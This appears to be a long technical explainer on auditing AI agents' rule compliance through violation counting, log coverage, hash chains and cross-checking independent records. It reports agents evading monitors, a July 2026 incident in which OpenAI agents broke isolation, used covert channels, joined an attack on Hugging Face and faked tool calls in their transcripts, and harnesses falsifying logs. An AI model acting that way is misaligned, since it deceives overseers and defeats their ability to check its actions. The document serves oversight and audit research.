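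Those 449 instances make up 62% of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude's logs, so counting every violating action mostly measures how often Claude broke a rule about message format. o4-mini never broke that rule, but it was the only model that changed customers' accounts without checking who they were, which it did seven times. Ranking the two models by these counts alone would put o4-mini ahead, though most airlines would surely consider the unverified account changes worse than badly formatted messages.

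One message can also count as two violations. AgentPex sorts rules into categories, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the ban on writing text and calling a tool in the same message could end up in both the workflow and output categories.

Percentages have the same problem. In Bhardwaj's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hard compliance of 94.6% with the contract enforced. This is the average share of hard constraints that the agent satisfied, not the share of sessions without a hard violation. The same sessions contained 1.93 hard violations on average.

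Counting by task is stricter than counting by attempt. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives an agent five attempts at each task and counts the task as safe only if no attempt contains a violation. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule on each attempt, 90% of its attempts are safe but only 59% (0.9⁵) of its tasks are.

The count also depends on whose logs are checked. One user's sessions accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, almost half. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, this may be because that user had written explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break.

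Counting violations by action rather than by run can change the rate a team reports, but it doesn't affect the claim that a rule held in every run, because a single violation refutes that claim either way.

### Runs that crash or stay unresolved

Suppose that 9,800 of the 10,000 runs finish without a violation and 200 crash, and that six of the crashed runs contain a completed connection to an outside address. A team that excludes crashed runs reports no violations in 9,800 runs, while a team that includes them reports six in 10,000. If the infrastructure shuts down any run with suspicious traffic, the crashed runs are the ones most likely to contain violations, and a team that excludes them as routine data cleaning may miss those violations.

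Published studies often exclude runs. Qu and colleagues left out runs that timed out on OpenHands, the product with the lowest rates of overeager behaviour. Sharma and colleagues dropped 26 of their 450 logs because the evaluating model had returned incomplete answers. These exclusions may not have changed the results much, but a reader can't tell without knowing what the excluded runs contained.

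Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, avoids the problem by deciding in advance which tasks belong in each denominator, however the run ends. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, gives incomplete or malformed actions a separate label unless they were unsafe, so an agent that fails to do anything gets no credit for safety.

The count also needs a rule for runs that nobody can judge. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* removes a run from the denominator if its judgment is unresolved and no violation was found. If 100 runs include five violating runs and ten unresolved ones, the violation rate is then 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. Treating the unresolved runs as compliant gives 5%, and treating them as violations gives 15%. Reporting the number of unresolved runs lets readers calculate all three rates.

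### When reviewers disagree

Even with an agreed definition, two people can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other, pairs of paid annotators answered yes-or-no questions about 53 transcripts and gave the same answer 68% of the time. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two experts agreed on 85% of 158 representative cases. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators with experience in agent safety disagreed on only six of 216 records. Having a written safety criterion for each case probably helped them, but the tasks and the annotators' backgrounds also differ between these studies. The researchers then excluded the six disputed records, so their automated evaluator was not tested on the hardest cases.

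When violations are rare, the percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags ten, but they have no flagged transcript in common. They disagree on 20 transcripts and agree on 980, which is 98% agreement, although they have never agreed on a violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce:

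κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here Pₑ = 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If the two sets of flagged transcripts had five in common, agreement would be 99% and κ about 0.49. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports values of −0.01 and −0.02 between a language model and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and explains that a few disagreements on rare cases are enough to produce such values. The annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* had a κ of 0.27.

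Disputed transcripts can determine whether a constraint is judged to hold across every run. Suppose two reviewers raise 20 flags in total. If five transcripts are flagged by both, the reviewers would report five violations under a rule that both must agree, and 15 under a rule that one flag is enough. If no transcript is flagged by both, they would report zero or 20. The team also has to choose between these rules.

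### Fixing the definition before reading the logs

Five yes-or-no choices (whether to count blocked attempts, implied limits, minor breaches, individual actions and crashed runs) already give 32 definitions of a violation. A team that chooses among them after reading the logs can usually find one that gives the result it wants, and may do so honestly. Someone who finds run 3,077 may believe that reading documentation is harmless, or that a crashed run was never a proper test, and either exception would remove the only completed connections in the experiment. A critic who wants to find a violation can widen the definition in the same way. If the team fixes the definition before reading the logs, neither can adjust it to fit the result.

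The argument against this is that people often don't know what to look for until they have read some logs. A team that wrote a rule about network addresses would probably not have thought of an agent using an approved server as a go-between, and would report no violations if that was all the agent did. Transluce chose its two behaviours only after reviewing individual sessions.

Definitions written after reading transcripts can also be easier to apply. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how language models respond when a user pushes them, had six coders label 198 transcripts not used as examples in its codebook. Their agreement with the author's labels was a κ of 0.68 to 0.81 when they used rules written before the codebook, and 0.84 to 0.91 when they used the codebook. But this shows only that the codebook conveys the author's judgment better, and the author could be wrong.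 In a related test on 50 transcripts, agreement among three human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 only after the author had ruled on their disputed labels, so 0.46 is the better guide to how much independent readers would agree.

The usual compromise is to revise the definition on one part of the logs and test it on another. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two coders labelled the same 40 turns of conversation, compared their answers and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then independently labelled a fresh sample of 100 turns by the agent and 100 by participants. Their agreement on this second sample shows whether the new definitions work on turns that weren't used in the revision.

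In the September experiment, the team could read 500 logs, add a clause about approved servers to the definition, then freeze it and apply it to the other 9,500. It should calculate any violation rate from only those 9,500. But the claim that the rule held in every run covers all 10,000, so a violation among the first 500 still refutes it. The team should also report the result under the original definition, so that readers can see what the revision changed. If the logs are detailed enough, the team can do all this without running the agent again. Qu and colleagues designed their records to allow new checks on old runs.

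Splitting the logs works poorly for rare violations that the team didn't anticipate. A kind of violation that occurs in only one of the 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of being among 500 logs chosen at random. If it turns up later in the other 9,500, the team can report the count under the fixed definition and describe the new case separately. It shouldn't ignore the case or quietly change the definition again.

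## Do the logs contain every run and every action?

A team that applies its definition of a violation to every log will still undercount violations if an agent broke the rule in a run or an action that was never logged. The September team has 10,000 logs, but that doesn't show that it started only 10,000 runs, or that each log records everything the agent did.

### Where gaps arise

| Gap | How it could arise in September | What could reveal it |
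| --- | --- | --- |
| A run without a log | The logging service was down when the run started. | The scheduler's list of the runs it started |
| A discarded run | A script deleted the logs of runs that crashed or timed out. | The same list, with the outcome of each run |
| A log that stops early | The logging software crashed before the agent finished. | A missing end marker, or later activity in another record |
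| A container reset | The infrastructure returned the sandbox and the log to an earlier state. | Effects outside the sandbox that no logged action explains |
| An action outside the recorded channel | A background script opened a connection, but the software logged only tool calls. | The firewall log |
| Missing reasoning | The developer kept the agent's messages but not its chain of thought. | Empty reasoning fields |
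| A helper agent with its own log | The agent gave part of its task to a second agent. | A request for help with no matching log |

Even a few discarded runs can matter when violations are rare. Qu and colleagues excluded 15 of 500 OpenHands runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 because they timed out. One of the other 485 was overeager, a rate of 0.2%. If all 15 excluded runs had been overeager too, the rate would have been 16 out of 500, or 3.2%. That is unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the published rate.

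The Hugging Face incident illustrates several other gaps. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in a software package repository. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

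Some of these agents went through container resets. A container is the closed software environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state and wiped the agent's recent activity from its transcript, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned finding messages there that it had written but did not remember sending.

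Other transcripts stopped too early. One agent had started a background process that posted a message whenever somebody ran a common file-archiving program. One of these messages appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript is missing, but can't rule out that the container kept running after the agent stopped. This is the same problem as the background script in run 212.

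The agents also communicated outside the main board. For example, they requested discussion pages with made-up names from a software hosting service. The repository stored those names, so a name could carry a message. A copy of the main board would not contain these messages.

Whether missing reasoning matters depends on the rule. A firewall log can be enough to check the network rule, because that rule concerns connections. Nian and colleagues likewise limit their measure of coverage to actions that matter for policy, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. But a rule against deliberately misleading users is much harder to check without the agent's reasoning, because a false statement could be a lie or a mistake.

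When an agent uses helper agents, the evidence can end up in separate logs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log contains B's call but not that A started the task. With only A's log, an auditor would find the request to B but no call to the outside service. The September rule covers any program the agent started, so the team needs the helpers' logs as well.

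### Measuring what is in the logs

To describe how much of a run a log contains, Nian and colleagues define four measures. Two of them concern individual actions. Let R be the set of relevant actions in a run, and C the set of those for which the log contains at least one field. For an action s, let N(s) be the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and L(s) the fields that the log contains. Then

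action coverage rate = |C| / |R|

record fidelity = the average of |N(s) ∩ L(s)| / |N(s)| over all actions s in C.

Suppose the agent in run 212 took 20 relevant actions and 18 of them appear in the log. The action coverage rate is 90%. If reconstructing an action requires the tool name, time, outcome and destination, and the log contains everything except the destination, record fidelity is 75%. Even so, the log can't show whether any of the 18 actions followed the network rule, because that depends only on the destination.

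For the other two measures, Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments, each an unbroken series of steps in the same phase, such as testing or waiting for approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of segments that an auditor can identify from the log. Gap burden is the total length, in steps or in time, of the segments that an auditor can't identify.

For example, a run might have five phases: 10 steps of setup, 60 of repair, 25 of testing, 100 of further repair and 5 of submission. If the log lacks the second round of repair, phase coverage is 80% and the gap burden is 100 steps. If it lacks the submission instead, phase coverage is still 80%, but the gap burden is 5 steps.

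It matters whether a log records each phase of an action, because the same action can look different depending on what led to it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and sends it with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or found a way around the check.

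All four measures compare the log with what happened, so nobody can calculate them from the log alone. By definition, a run with no relevant actions has an action coverage rate of 100%, because there was nothing to record. If the logging software fails at the start of a run that did include relevant actions, the log is empty and the true rate is 0%, but someone who took the list of relevant actions from the log would find none and wrongly report 100%.

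Phase coverage has a similar weakness, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. If a log contains no approval phase, there may have been no approval, or the software may not have recorded it. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved.

Even very high coverage can miss a violation. If each of 10,000 runs has 20 relevant actions, 99.9% coverage leaves 200 of the 200,000 actions unrecorded. One forbidden connection among those 200 would make the claim about September false.

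### Two worlds with the same records

Zhao and colleagues prove that good logging software and having no reason to think anything is missing aren't enough for a verdict of "supported". The proof in the opening section covered the case where the audited party writes all the records. Their general version also allows for independent records and shows what those must contain.

As before, they assume that the audited party may leave an action out of its own records but never invents one. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records what passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records.

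A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim is false.

The first step is a lemma that extends the earlier argument to any set of records. If a sound rule is given the same records in two worlds, but the claim holds in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

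A sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, a violating action could be added without changing any independent record that the rule reads.

To prove it, take any world. If the claim fails there, "supported" is wrong. If the claim holds, add a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The audited party's records don't change, and by assumption neither do the independent ones. The claim therefore holds in one world and fails in another with the same records, so by the lemma the verdict is "undecidable". A sound rule therefore can't return "supported" in any world.

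In run 212, the script might have done nothing after it started, or it might have connected to an outside address. If the team has only its own logs, both cases could leave the same records. With the firewall log, the assumption behind the proof fails, because a connection through the firewall would add an entry that the team can't remove. "Supported" then becomes possible.

It does not become certain, however. If the sandbox had a second route to the network, the agent could connect through it without changing the firewall log, and the proof would apply again. The proof also applies to a rule against reading other users' files, since reading a file on the same machine sends nothing through the firewall. An independent record helps only with actions that must leave a trace in it.

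Signing the team's own log wouldn't help either, because an action that never entered the log leaves nothing to sign.

The proof applies to honest and dishonest teams alike, because it concerns what a reader can rule out from the records. But it sets a very high standard, since a sound rule can never be wrong. The proof therefore treats a logger that misses half of all connections the same as one that misses one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues explicitly leave out sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), which auditors use to reach conclusions without certainty. If a team opened 1,000 test connections and found all of them in its logs, this would be good evidence that the logger works, even though it couldn't rule out a missing connection.

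### Comparing two records in both directions

When there is an independent record, an auditor can compare it with the agent's log in two ways. The auditor can look up each log entry in the independent record to test whether the logged events happened (called "occurrence" in auditing standards), and look up each entry of the independent record in the log to test whether the log includes every event ("completeness").

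The firm with the emailing agent shows why both directions are necessary. Its agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. An auditor who only checks the log against the gateway will match all three emails and miss the fourth, which shows up when the gateway's records are checked against the log.

Zhao and colleagues give three possible explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its software did not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no permission matching this email, but that doesn't prove the agent broke a constraint, because someone else may have sent it. Whether the agent did so stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The firm could avoid this uncertainty in future by having the gateway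 record which program sent each email.

The same comparison for the September experiment has four possible results for each connection:

| Agent's log | Firewall log | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| present | present | The agent opened the connection, and the auditor can check the address. |
| present | absent | The connection failed before it reached the firewall, went around it, or fell into a gap in the firewall log. |
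| absent | present | A background script opened it, the logging software failed, or another program used the same sandbox. |
| absent | absent | There was no connection, or neither record captured it. |

Two records can agree because both missed the same connection, so agreement supports the claim only if no connection could avoid the firewall. The auditor also has to know which run made each connection. If several runs share one network address, the firewall log has the same problem as the shared email account. Giving each run its own address would solve this.

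Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, turns the comparison into a pass-or-fail test for a fixed set of objects, such as the files in a folder. The test compares snapshots taken before and after the run to find what changed, then checks those changes against the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. The run passes only if the changes and the logged actions contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times. Metere calls this test biconditional because every change needs a matching log entry and every such entry needs a matching change.

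Suppose the log lists the deletion of file A and an edit to file B, but the snapshots show that files A and C are gone and B is unchanged. The run fails both because no logged action explains the loss of C and because the logged edit to B had no effect.

The test catches four faults: an action that bypassed the approval step, a log entry for something that never happened, an approved action that failed without an error message, and an approved action that hit the wrong target. Metere simulated 27,000 runs, 5,400 with no fault and 5,400 with each of the four faults. The test flagged every faulty run and none of the others. Each fault was a mismatch that the test detects by definition, so the result confirms only that the software compares the two lists correctly. It does not show that the snapshots would capture everything a real agent does.

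Metere also lists what the test misses. If the agent writes false figures to a file it had permission to edit, the operation and target match, so the run passes. An agent that reads a file and secretly sends its contents elsewhere changes nothing in the folder. If a person edits a file during the run, D includes a change the agent didn't make. Snapshots before and after a run also can't reveal an unlogged change that the agent reversed during the run.

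Comparing files is not much use for checking the network rule, because an upload doesn't change them. The team has to compare its logs with the firewall log instead.

### Recording on two channels

Qu and colleagues built a recording system for coding agents that combines two channels with file snapshots. For the first channel, they put a small program called a shim in front of 31 sensitive shell commands, including those for deleting files and downloading from the web. When the agent calls one of these commands, the shim records the time, the run, the command and its arguments, and the agent's current folder.

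The shim alone would miss many actions, because coding agents can read, search and edit files with built-in tools that don't use the shell. The second channel is therefore the stream of events that the agent product reports. An adapter program of about 100 lines converts each product's events into the same format as the shim's entries.

The system also computes a hash of every file before and after the run and keeps a full copy of the folder at the end. If an agent writes a script that deletes a file directly, the shim has no deletion command to record, but comparing the hashes shows that the file is gone. Unlike the event stream, this check doesn't depend on the agent product reporting its own actions.

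Some actions still go unrecorded. Qu and colleagues cite changes to a remote service that the network logger doesn't capture and data that exists only in a program's memory. They recommend listing every place where the agent could have an effect in each scenario, and checking before the run that the system monitors all of them. This works for a small test folder but would be much harder for an agent with open access to the internet, where nobody can list every place in advance.

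Gaps in the records can also cause false alarms. In a sample of 50 runs, the checking program flagged 25, and human annotators confirmed only 19. Qu and colleagues attribute the errors largely to scenarios where the copy of the folder made at the end of the run was empty, so a check reported a violation with nothing to examine. A team that treats a missing file as evidence of a violation should first confirm that the copy is complete.

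### Estimating coverage after an incident

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to estimate after the fact how complete the logs were. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The board was a separate record of some of the same actions, since the command that posted each message should appear in its author's transcript.

They drew 100 messages at random from those written between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. The results were:

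| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

In METR's more detailed breakdown, the middle group adds up to seven messages instead of six, so one may be counted twice. Three of these were written after their author's transcript ended, and a container reset had erased the record of two others being written.

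From this, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because an agent's transcripts can be missing some of what it did. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased about 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which fits the results of the tracing.

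With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100% for the agents and from about 86% to 97% for the actions. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess, but the sample alone doesn't rule out a slightly lower figure. The AI agent may also have matched some messages to the wrong author or overlooked the right one.

A more serious limitation is that the sample came from the board. An agent that took part in the attack without posting there could not appear in the sample, and might not appear among the transcripts either, because most of those came from a search for the board's name. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package repository. METR's understanding was consistent with this estimate, but METR did not check the figure carefully. Agents also shared files through outside services, though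 METR's scans suggested that this was a small minority of their communication.

The method had already exposed a much larger gap. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of the 15 to an author. OpenAI later traced six. It then tried about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%, which led to an estimate that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided the larger set. While working with it, the investigators discovered that some agents had faked tool calls in their transcripts.

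The activity missing from the final set may also differ from the rest. If one violation occurred at a random moment and the transcripts contain 90% of the activity, there is a 10% chance that the violation is missing. But METR found weak evidence that some resets happened because agents had broken out of their containers and were experimenting with ways to fake tool calls. If so, the erased parts are more likely than average to contain violations, and the chance of missing one is higher than 10%.

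### What an incomplete log can still settle

Incomplete logs are an old problem in computer science, and some rules can still be checked despite the gaps. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each fact in a rule as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the rule as the current log allows and returns the rest as a "residual policy", which it checks in the same way when more information arrives. They designed it with the US health privacy rule HIPAA in mind. Parts of HIPAA depend on judgments that no log contains.

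If the rule is "every upload goes to an approved server and contains no customer data" and the log doesn't show what the uploaded files contained, an upload to an unapproved server still breaks the rule. For an upload to an approved server, the algorithm drops the server condition and leaves only the question of whether the file contained customer data. A person can then answer that question instead of reviewing the whole run. Under Nian and colleagues' stricter definition, a single missing field makes the whole rule undecidable.

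The general principle is that a verdict is safe if it would be the same however the gaps were filled. For a log with gaps but no false entries, this gives:

| Rule | Log shows | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No connection to an outside address | one such connection | broken |
| No connection to an outside address | none | undecidable |
| The agent submits its work at least once | one submission | kept |
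| The agent submits its work at least once | none | undecidable |
| At most 200 tool calls | 230 calls | broken |
| At most 200 tool calls | 150 calls | undecidable |
| No package installed without prior approval | an installation, but no approval | undecidable |

More of these cases can be settled when other facts limit what could have happened in a gap. For example, if the log with 150 tool calls has a single gap of 30 seconds and the software allows at most one call per second, the agent made no more than about 180 calls and kept the rule. If a complete record of approvals contains none for the installed package, the agent broke the last rule. Garg and colleagues prove that when a log contains every relevant action, their algorithm can enforce all safety and co-safety properties. A co-safety property is one that can be confirmed from a finite initial part of a run, such as "the agent submits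 its work at least once".

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis et al., 2016) distinguishes strong compliance, which needs no assumptions about missing events, from conditional compliance, which depends on such assumptions. A run with an installation but no recorded approval could be conditionally compliant, on the assumption that an approval took place and the software failed to record it. If the auditor reports this assumption along with the verdict, the team knows that the verdict depends on an event for which there is no evidence, and can check whether the approval took place.

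Entries can also arrive late, which matters when checking a run in progress. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a way to check rules about timing and data values when messages to the monitor can be delayed or lost. In the September experiment, a monitor might receive the record of an installation before the record of the approval that preceded it. Treating the approval as unknown, rather than as not given, lets the monitor wait for more information instead of raising a false alarm.

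These methods work only if the checker knows which facts are unknown. Numbering the log entries helps, because a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. But it can't reveal the connections that the script in run 212 may have opened, because only actions that reach the logging software are numbered.

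## Can the records be trusted not to have been altered?

Suppose the log of run 6,412 records the prohibited upload, but somebody with access to the log folder replaces the hosting site's address with the submission server's before an auditor opens the log. The log still has the right number of entries and no empty fields, so a search for gaps finds nothing, and the run appears to have followed the network rule.

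The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add entries but not change or delete them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of this kind. The account that writes the log can add and read rows, and the database rejects any attempt to edit or delete one. But the database's owner can switch this protection off or empty the table, so an auditor who relies on it has to trust the owner.

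### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain doesn't prevent changes, but makes them detectable. The logging software stores each entry with a hash that it calculates from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. In the system that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested, the formula is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i in a standard format, ‖ joins the two pieces of data, SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

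SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. Each entry eᵢ is the number of the address the agent contacted: 12 for the package server, 77 for the public hosting site and 15 for the submission server. The hash hᵢ is the last two digits of 7hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, and h₀ is 1.

| Entry | Address | Calculation | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
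| 2 | 77 | 7 × 19 + 77 = 210 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 × 10 + 15 = 85 | 85 |

An auditor checks the log by recalculating each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it. Now somebody changes the 77 in entry 2 to 15, to make the upload look like a submission. The result depends on how many of the stored hashes they also replace:

| What the editor replaces | Check of entry 1 | Check of entry 2 | Check of entry 3 |
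| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address 2 | passes | fails (48, but the log has 10) | passes |
| Address 2 and hash 2 | passes | passes | fails (51, but the log has 85) |
| Address 2, hash 2 and hash 3 | passes | passes | passes |

Someone who edits an entry has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end, because correcting one hash makes the next one wrong. A computer can do this in moments, and the rewritten chain passes every check.

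The toy function also makes it easy to find two entries with the same hash. Changing 77 to 177 leaves hash 2 at 10, so the auditor would miss that edit. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share one.

### Signatures and checkpoints

A digital signature is a value that the writer calculates from some data with a secret key, and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. If the writer signs the last hash, 85, an intruder who rewrites the chain can't produce a valid signature for the new last hash, 51, but the team that holds the key can. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing a log late doesn't certify its earlier history. If the September team signs its logs on 1 October, the signatures can't show whether anyone edited the logs in September.

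To protect against the log's own writer altering it, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which records the log's length and last hash at a given time. If an outside auditor received "3 entries, last hash 85" on the day of the run, the rewritten chain ending in 51 doesn't match it.

A checkpoint also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of a log. If somebody deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes, 19 and 10, are still correct, so they don't reveal the deletion. Shaw credits Ma and Tsudik with naming this the truncation attack. A checkpoint protects only the entries already in the log when it is sent, so a team that sends one every midnight can rewrite up to a day of entries undetected.

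The holder of a checkpoint doesn't need to see the log. Dai and colleagues used a public service to timestamp the latest hash, and no one can read the entries from that hash. Shaw's system calculates its checkpoints with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the team needs to show the auditor only that entry and about 20 hashes.

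### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they are protected from later changes:

| Level | Name | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection. |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them. |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry invalidates the links after it. |
| 3 | Signed | Entries or batches carry signatures that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. |

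Level 3 doesn't require an outside checkpoint, though, so a team that holds its own key could rewrite its log, sign it again and still be at level 3. An auditor therefore also has to ask who holds the key and whether anyone else holds a checkpoint.

Reaching level 3 need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, a run with 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer, whereas a language model typically needs one to 30 seconds for a single response. These measurements include the time Aegis spends scanning calls and applying its rules, so they overstate the delay from protecting the log alone. Some of the same researchers developed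 Aegis, and they would like others to replicate the result.

### A log can verify and still be incomplete

Verification checks only the entries that are in the log. Zhao and colleagues note that the emailing firm's log, which is signed and hash-chained, passes verification even though it lists only three of the four emails the gateway recorded.

Entries can also be lost by accident. Shaw tested for this in a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The service saves each decision in a hash chain before returning it, and if it can't save a decision, it doesn't return one. Shaw subjected it to 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that the service returned was in the chain.

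For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk, then crashed it in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, and all the chains still verified. An outside checkpoint would have helped only if it already covered the lost entries. It probably wouldn't have covered them, because a crash with this setting loses entries from the last few hundred milliseconds.

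The chain could also make it look as if more had happened than really did. In the 70 runs, it contained 287 decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry that allows a tool call is therefore not evidence that the call took place.

### When entries are false from the start

A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues tested this with the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a widely used coding harness, and then made aider falsify that log in 28 runs. In half of them, aider left out the model's first reply. In the other half, it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that every test passed.

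Meanwhile, a separate process kept a log outside the harness. It recorded every request to the model and every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues compared the two logs in both directions:

| What the harness did | Runs | Flagged by its own hash chain | Flagged by comparison with the outside log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out a reply | 14 | 0 | 14 |
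| Added a false paragraph | 14 | 0 | 14 |

On 28 aider logs that nobody had falsified, the comparison raised no alarm.

The zeros were certain in advance because the harness calculates its chain from whatever it writes, true or false. The 28 detections are more informative, but the test was easy because it covered only one harness and two kinds of falsification, both of which the researchers chose.

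They also ran harder tests. In one, they fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with another company's model, for a total of 84 runs. They then made one change to a copy of each of 66 logs, and the comparison found 64 of the changes. The check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of the 84 originals. An earlier test on 115 altered logs found 109 of the changes, but its false-positive rate is harder to judge because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading the original logs. The check flagged 37 of the 115 originals with only the exceptions named in advance, and one with all of the exceptions.

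In another test, a language model that knew the rules tried to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded because the rule checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. A stricter version of the rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged two of 21 genuine logs from one harness.

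Careful reading often fails to detect altered logs, so it is a poor substitute for comparing them with a second log. Claude Sonnet 5, the best reader at telling altered logs from genuine ones, flagged 49% of 115 altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects them all and prompts it again, but saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, most of them for this reason. Rejected calls never run, so their absence wouldn't affect a count of completed connections, but it could make a count of attempts too low.

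### Why the writer matters more than the cryptography

In the experiment with aider, all 28 falsifications could be detected from the outside log and none from the harness's own log. Both logs had hash chains, but the results differed because the harness controlled what entered its own log and not what entered the outside one. The outside log still needs a hash chain, since somebody could edit it later, but the chain is useful only if the entries were right to begin with.

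Falsified logs also occur outside experiments. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed from the Hugging Face incident. Yet when Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, it found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from a second company gave the same result.

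Having a separate program write the log isn't enough if that program gets its information from the harness. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its log. The outside record of messages to the model contained the same false result. But the outside record of programs run included the test's exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 honest ones.

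The September team therefore needs a record made at the point where the action happens, which for network connections is the firewall.

The harness and the outside process also need separate permissions. In the original setup, they used the same database account, so the harness could have added entries in the outside process's name. None of the harnesses did. For later tests, the researchers created separate accounts and confirmed that the database rejected a forged entry.

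Whoever runs the whole system could still rewrite both logs. The model provider has its own copy of the messages, and for the 84 runs its copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly. For two other harnesses, tested later, it returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. If the September evaluators and the infrastructure team work for the same company, sending checkpoints of the firewall log to an outsider would expose later edits, but not connections the log never included.

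### What separation costs

Dai and colleagues wrote the software for the outside log in about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The software delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The outside log took up 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked, mainly because some harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. At that ratio, the outside log would take up about 28 gigabytes for 10,000 logs of one megabyte each.

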